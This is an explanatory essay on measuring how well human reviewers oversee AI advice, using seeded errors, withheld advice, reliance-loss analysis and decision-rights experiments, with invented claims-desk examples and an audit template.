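Suppose an insurer plants errors in the advice its reviewers see, and offers a randomly chosen half of the reviewers a large reward for each error they catch. Reviewers on ordinary pay catch 20% of the planted errors, and those offered the reward catch 72%.

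The insurer assigned the reward at random, so the two groups should have similar skills. They also have the same right to override the AI and see equally good advice from it. The 52-point gap therefore measures the effect of incentives, so the reviewers on ordinary pay could probably have caught at least 72% of the errors, although they caught only 20%.

The remaining 28 points are harder to interpret. The reviewers may lack the skill to see those errors, they may see them but not dare to override, or the reward may still be too small. Testing several rewards would help check the last explanation. If $20 per catch brings detection to 60%, $50 to 71% and $100 to 72%, a larger reward probably wouldn't raise detection much further.

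The insurer could separate skill from authority by asking reviewers to confidentially mark any advice they believe is wrong, whether or not they override it. If they mark 85% of the seeded errors but override only 72%, they noticed 13% but let them through, and missed the remaining 15%.

A reviewer can also earn the whole reward by rejecting everything, so the insurer must count how often she overturns good advice. It could deduct money for each of those mistakes. If 5% of cases contain a seeded error, a catch earns $50, and overturning a right answer costs $5, rejecting everything costs her an average of $2.25 per case.

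Repeating the test every few years can reveal a loss of skill that ordinary records would hide:

| Year of test | Seeded errors caught on ordinary pay | Caught with the large reward |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 72% |
| Fourth year | 20% | 45% |

Here exercised control stays the same while capacity falls by 27 points. The comparison works only if, in both years, the errors are equally hard and reviewers care equally about the reward. A short test may also overstate what people can sustain, because someone who reads intently for an hour to win a prize may be unable to do so every day.

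The insurer should also give both groups the same feedback, or none, so that the effects of pay and feedback aren't mixed, as they were in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

Airports have long used seeded errors to test screeners, the security officers who check X-ray images of passengers' bags for rare dangers. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to some of these images and records whether the screener spots it. Like the claims reviewer, screeners look through many cases with nothing to find, though they don't usually review an AI's answer.

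*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they fall below a minimum detection rate.

The practice seems to improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the practice compared with those that hadn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, but Becker and colleagues found a similar benefit in the laboratory.

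In one experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among shapes that resembled them. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, usually the same one. With these added, students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.7%.

| | Target common among the extra displays | Target rare among the extra displays |
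|---|---|---|
| Share of all displays with this target, before | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all displays with this target, after | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Detection in ordinary displays, before | 70.5% | 66.9% |
| Detection in ordinary displays, after | 78.9% | 69.9% (could be chance) |

In another experiment, the extra displays contained only one of the two targets, and students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had been seeing often, which may explain this. In three of the four experiments, they also searched slightly longer before deciding that there was no target. Seeding therefore changed both where students looked and how hard they searched.

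Announcing that errors will be seeded can change the ordinary behaviour a study is meant to measure. At an AI error rate of 1%, a claims reviewer approves everything unread, because a check costs her $0.50 and is worth only $0.16. Her employer then announces that it will add errors to 5% of cases, and she gains as much from catching these as from catching real ones. About 6% of the answers she sees are now wrong, so a check is worth $0.95 and she reads every file. The employer finds that she catches 80% of the errors, but she would catch none if it stopped seeding.

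Hiding which displays are extra may not solve this problem. In the 81-person experiment, the extra displays looked like all the others and half of the students got no feedback on them, but those students' detection still improved. People seem to notice how often they find something and adjust.

Seeding errors in very few cases should disturb behaviour less, but it gives little information about each reviewer. At a rate of 1%, a reviewer who handles 1,000 claims sees about ten seeded errors. If she catches four, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. An employer would have to combine results from many reviewers or wait months.

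Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. Some showed an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The screeners found such problems in 65% of the images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with threats projected into bags.

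These screeners knew that every image was artificial and had time to study it, so they probably noticed more flaws than they would at work. But a screener who learns to look for those flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

Yin and colleagues suggest seeding the test with the AI's own past mistakes. This would avoid such flaws, but only mistakes that somebody noticed can be seeded. If the AI also makes errors that everyone misses, the test will omit them and the measured detection rate will be too high.

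### Asking for an answer without the AI

Researchers can also measure skill by having people work without advice. They can withhold the advice completely, or record a person's own answer before showing it. The following invented results cover only cases in which the AI is wrong:

| Group | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No advice | 70% |
| Answers first, then sees the advice | 62% |
| Sees the advice immediately | 30% |

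The first group's score measures how well people do the task alone. The second group scores eight points lower because the wrong advice leads some people to abandon a right answer. The third group scores another 32 points lower. Its members may have made less effort, or the advice may have misled them even though they read carefully. To help separate these explanations, the study could add a fourth group that sees the advice immediately and receives a large reward for accuracy. If that group got 58% right, most of the 32 points would be due to incentives.

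However, asking people for a first answer changes how they behave. A reviewer who would have approved a claim unread now has to open the file, so the 62% measures what she can do when the procedure makes her think, not what she does in a job where the advice is already on the screen. If nobody rewards her for the first answer, she may also type in a guess and wait for the AI.

This difference between the second and third groups doesn't always appear. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some gave a prediction before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, while others saw the AI's prediction with the question. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. But rearrest is hard to predict from a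 short profile, so extra thought may have helped little.

People may also misreport a first answer if it affects the result. Agarwal and colleagues gave this as one reason for not studying systems that collect a person's judgement and then combine it with the AI's. For example, a doctor might put the chance of disease at 60%, expect the AI to say 20%, and know that the hospital will average the two figures. If she reports 100% to bring the average to 60%, her recorded answer will be a poor guide to her skill.

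Withholding advice in a random tenth of cases avoids that problem and lets an employer track skill over time. But the reviewer can see that the advice is missing, and may work harder on those cases. Doing a task alone is also different from spotting a flaw in a persuasive answer. Shaw and Nave's paid participants, for example, did much better without AI than when it gave them a wrong answer. And if the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, withholding its advice will expose customers to more mistakes.

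### Relying too much or in the wrong cases

If researchers record a person's own answer before she sees the AI's, they can tell what kind of mistake she makes when using the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often she follows the AI when its answer differs from her first one. They leave out cases where the two answers agree because those cases don't show whose answer she followed.

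In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, a reviewer and an AI disagree about whether to pay each one, so exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty claims are routine, and the AI is right on 45 of them. The other 50 are unusual, and the AI is right on 15. The reviewer follows the AI on 40 routine claims and 30 unusual ones.

| How someone could decide | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 60 |
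| Follow the AI on routine claims only | 80 |
| Follow the AI on 70 claims, chosen as well as possible | 72 |
| What the reviewer does | 60 |

The best policy is to follow the AI on 50 claims, but she follows it on 70. Even if she had chosen those 70 perfectly, by including every routine claim, she would have got only 72 right. She therefore loses 80 − 72 = 8 correct decisions by relying on the AI too much, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 72 − 60 = 12 by following the AI on some of the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss.

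They express both losses as shares of the most a person and an AI could gain by working together. Here that maximum is 80 − 60 = 20 decisions, so her reliance loss is 40% and her discrimination loss is 60%. Together the losses equal the entire possible gain, so she does no better than someone who always follows the AI.

A colleague who follows the AI on exactly 50 claims has an ideal level of reliance, but if she picks those claims at random, she gets only 50 right on average. All of her loss comes from poor discrimination, so telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not fix it.

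Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

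In another experiment, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained very little from the human answers. Such a task can't show who is good at choosing when to override the AI, because overriding is almost never worthwhile.

The perfect decision-maker is also hard to model when every case is different. If researchers choose the best answers using the same results they later use for scoring, they give that decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which makes real people look worse. Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases to reduce this problem and reached the same conclusions.

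Their method alone can't show whether a reviewer follows the AI on the wrong claims because she can't tell routine from unusual ones or because she hasn't read them. Measuring both losses under ordinary and high stakes would help. If a large reward cut her discrimination loss from 12 decisions to 3, she could tell the claims apart but had little reason to under ordinary stakes.

### What the right to decide is worth

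People may also keep control of a decision because they like deciding, even if someone else would decide better. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to measure this preference separately from the money a decision earns.

In a simplified version of their experiment, a person can choose a project herself, with a 60% chance of winning $10, or let someone else choose. She states the lowest chance of success at which she would let the other person decide. If she answers 70%, she values a 60% chance with control as much as a 70% chance without it.

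Later, the researchers offer her the same two gambles as lotteries, with no decision attached, and ask how much money she would accept in place of each. Suppose she values the 60% lottery at $5.40 and the 70% lottery at $6.30. She had been willing to give up the better lottery to keep control, so control was worth the $0.90 difference to her.

The second step matters because she might dislike risk, which would affect how much a higher chance of winning is worth to her. In the real experiment, the other person's effort determined the chance of success, and the lotteries kept the payoffs to both people the same. Bartling and colleagues found that people required lotteries worth about 17% more to them, on average, to give up control than the ones they had with control.

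This shows that people value formal authority, but not that they use it well. Someone might pay to keep the final say on insurance claims and then approve every claim without reading it. Another reviewer might override good advice because she enjoys making her own choice, which would raise her override rate even though she wasn't checking the claims more carefully.

No study appears to have applied the full method to a current AI system. The closest study is by Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), who used the method in France and Japan, with a computer program as the other decision-maker in part of the experiment. They tested whether people want control because it gives them independence from others, power over others, or self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. That motive should apply to AI too, since a person who hands a decision to a machine is no longer relying on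 herself.

Other experiments measure how willing people are to delegate, without isolating the value of control. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) let participants hand over hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person, with money at stake. People delegated too little to both, even when they knew both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI, so distrust of machines can't fully explain why they delegated too little.

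In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that negotiated for them, although the AI that negotiated produced the largest gains. Some said they wanted to keep control, and others said they didn't trust AI. Researchers could separate these reasons with the two-step method if they fixed the AI's chance of success and made sure participants believed the figure.

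*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) argues that people who remain answerable for a decision's outcome may reasonably hesitate to give up control of it. When a decision is morally uncomfortable, however, people can prefer to hand it over. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Hüholt and Szech in which people delegated moral choices, with real donations at stake, more often to an AI than to another person. People may even be willing to pay to avoid making such choices themselves.

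### What an agency audit should report

Organisations that publish override rates, or auditors such as RAND that examine them, could use these designs to explain the rates. In the invented example below, three claims desks each override about 2% of AI advice.

| | Desk A | Desk B | Desk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Pay rule | Salary | Bonus for each claim closed | Salary |
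| Claims per reviewer per day | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| AI error rate | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Consequences of overriding | None | Ten minutes of extra forms | None |
| Seeded errors caught under ordinary conditions | 80% | 16% | 16% |
| Seeded errors caught under high stakes | 84% | 78% | 20% |

Reviewers at Desk A rarely override because there are few errors to correct. Those at Desk B can find most errors, but their pay, workload and paperwork discourage them from looking. At Desk C, a large reward makes almost no difference and overriding has no penalty, so the reviewers probably lack the skill or information to find errors. The auditor should still try a larger reward before concluding this.

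The high-stakes test should give reviewers enough time to use their skill. If Desk B's reviewers still had to process 300 claims a day during the test, they might score low only because they were rushed. The auditor should report the workload both during the test and on an ordinary day.

To find the AI's error rate, someone independent must recheck a random sample of all its answers, including those that reviewers approved. The auditor can't rely on overrides, because reviewers miss some errors and override some correct answers. Ten errors in a sample of 1,000 answers are consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.8%, so the report should give the range.

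Company records show some of the consequences of overriding, such as how often managers reverse an override, how much extra work it takes and whether anyone has been disciplined for it. But reviewers may fear consequences that have never happened, so the auditor should also ask them in confidence what they expect.
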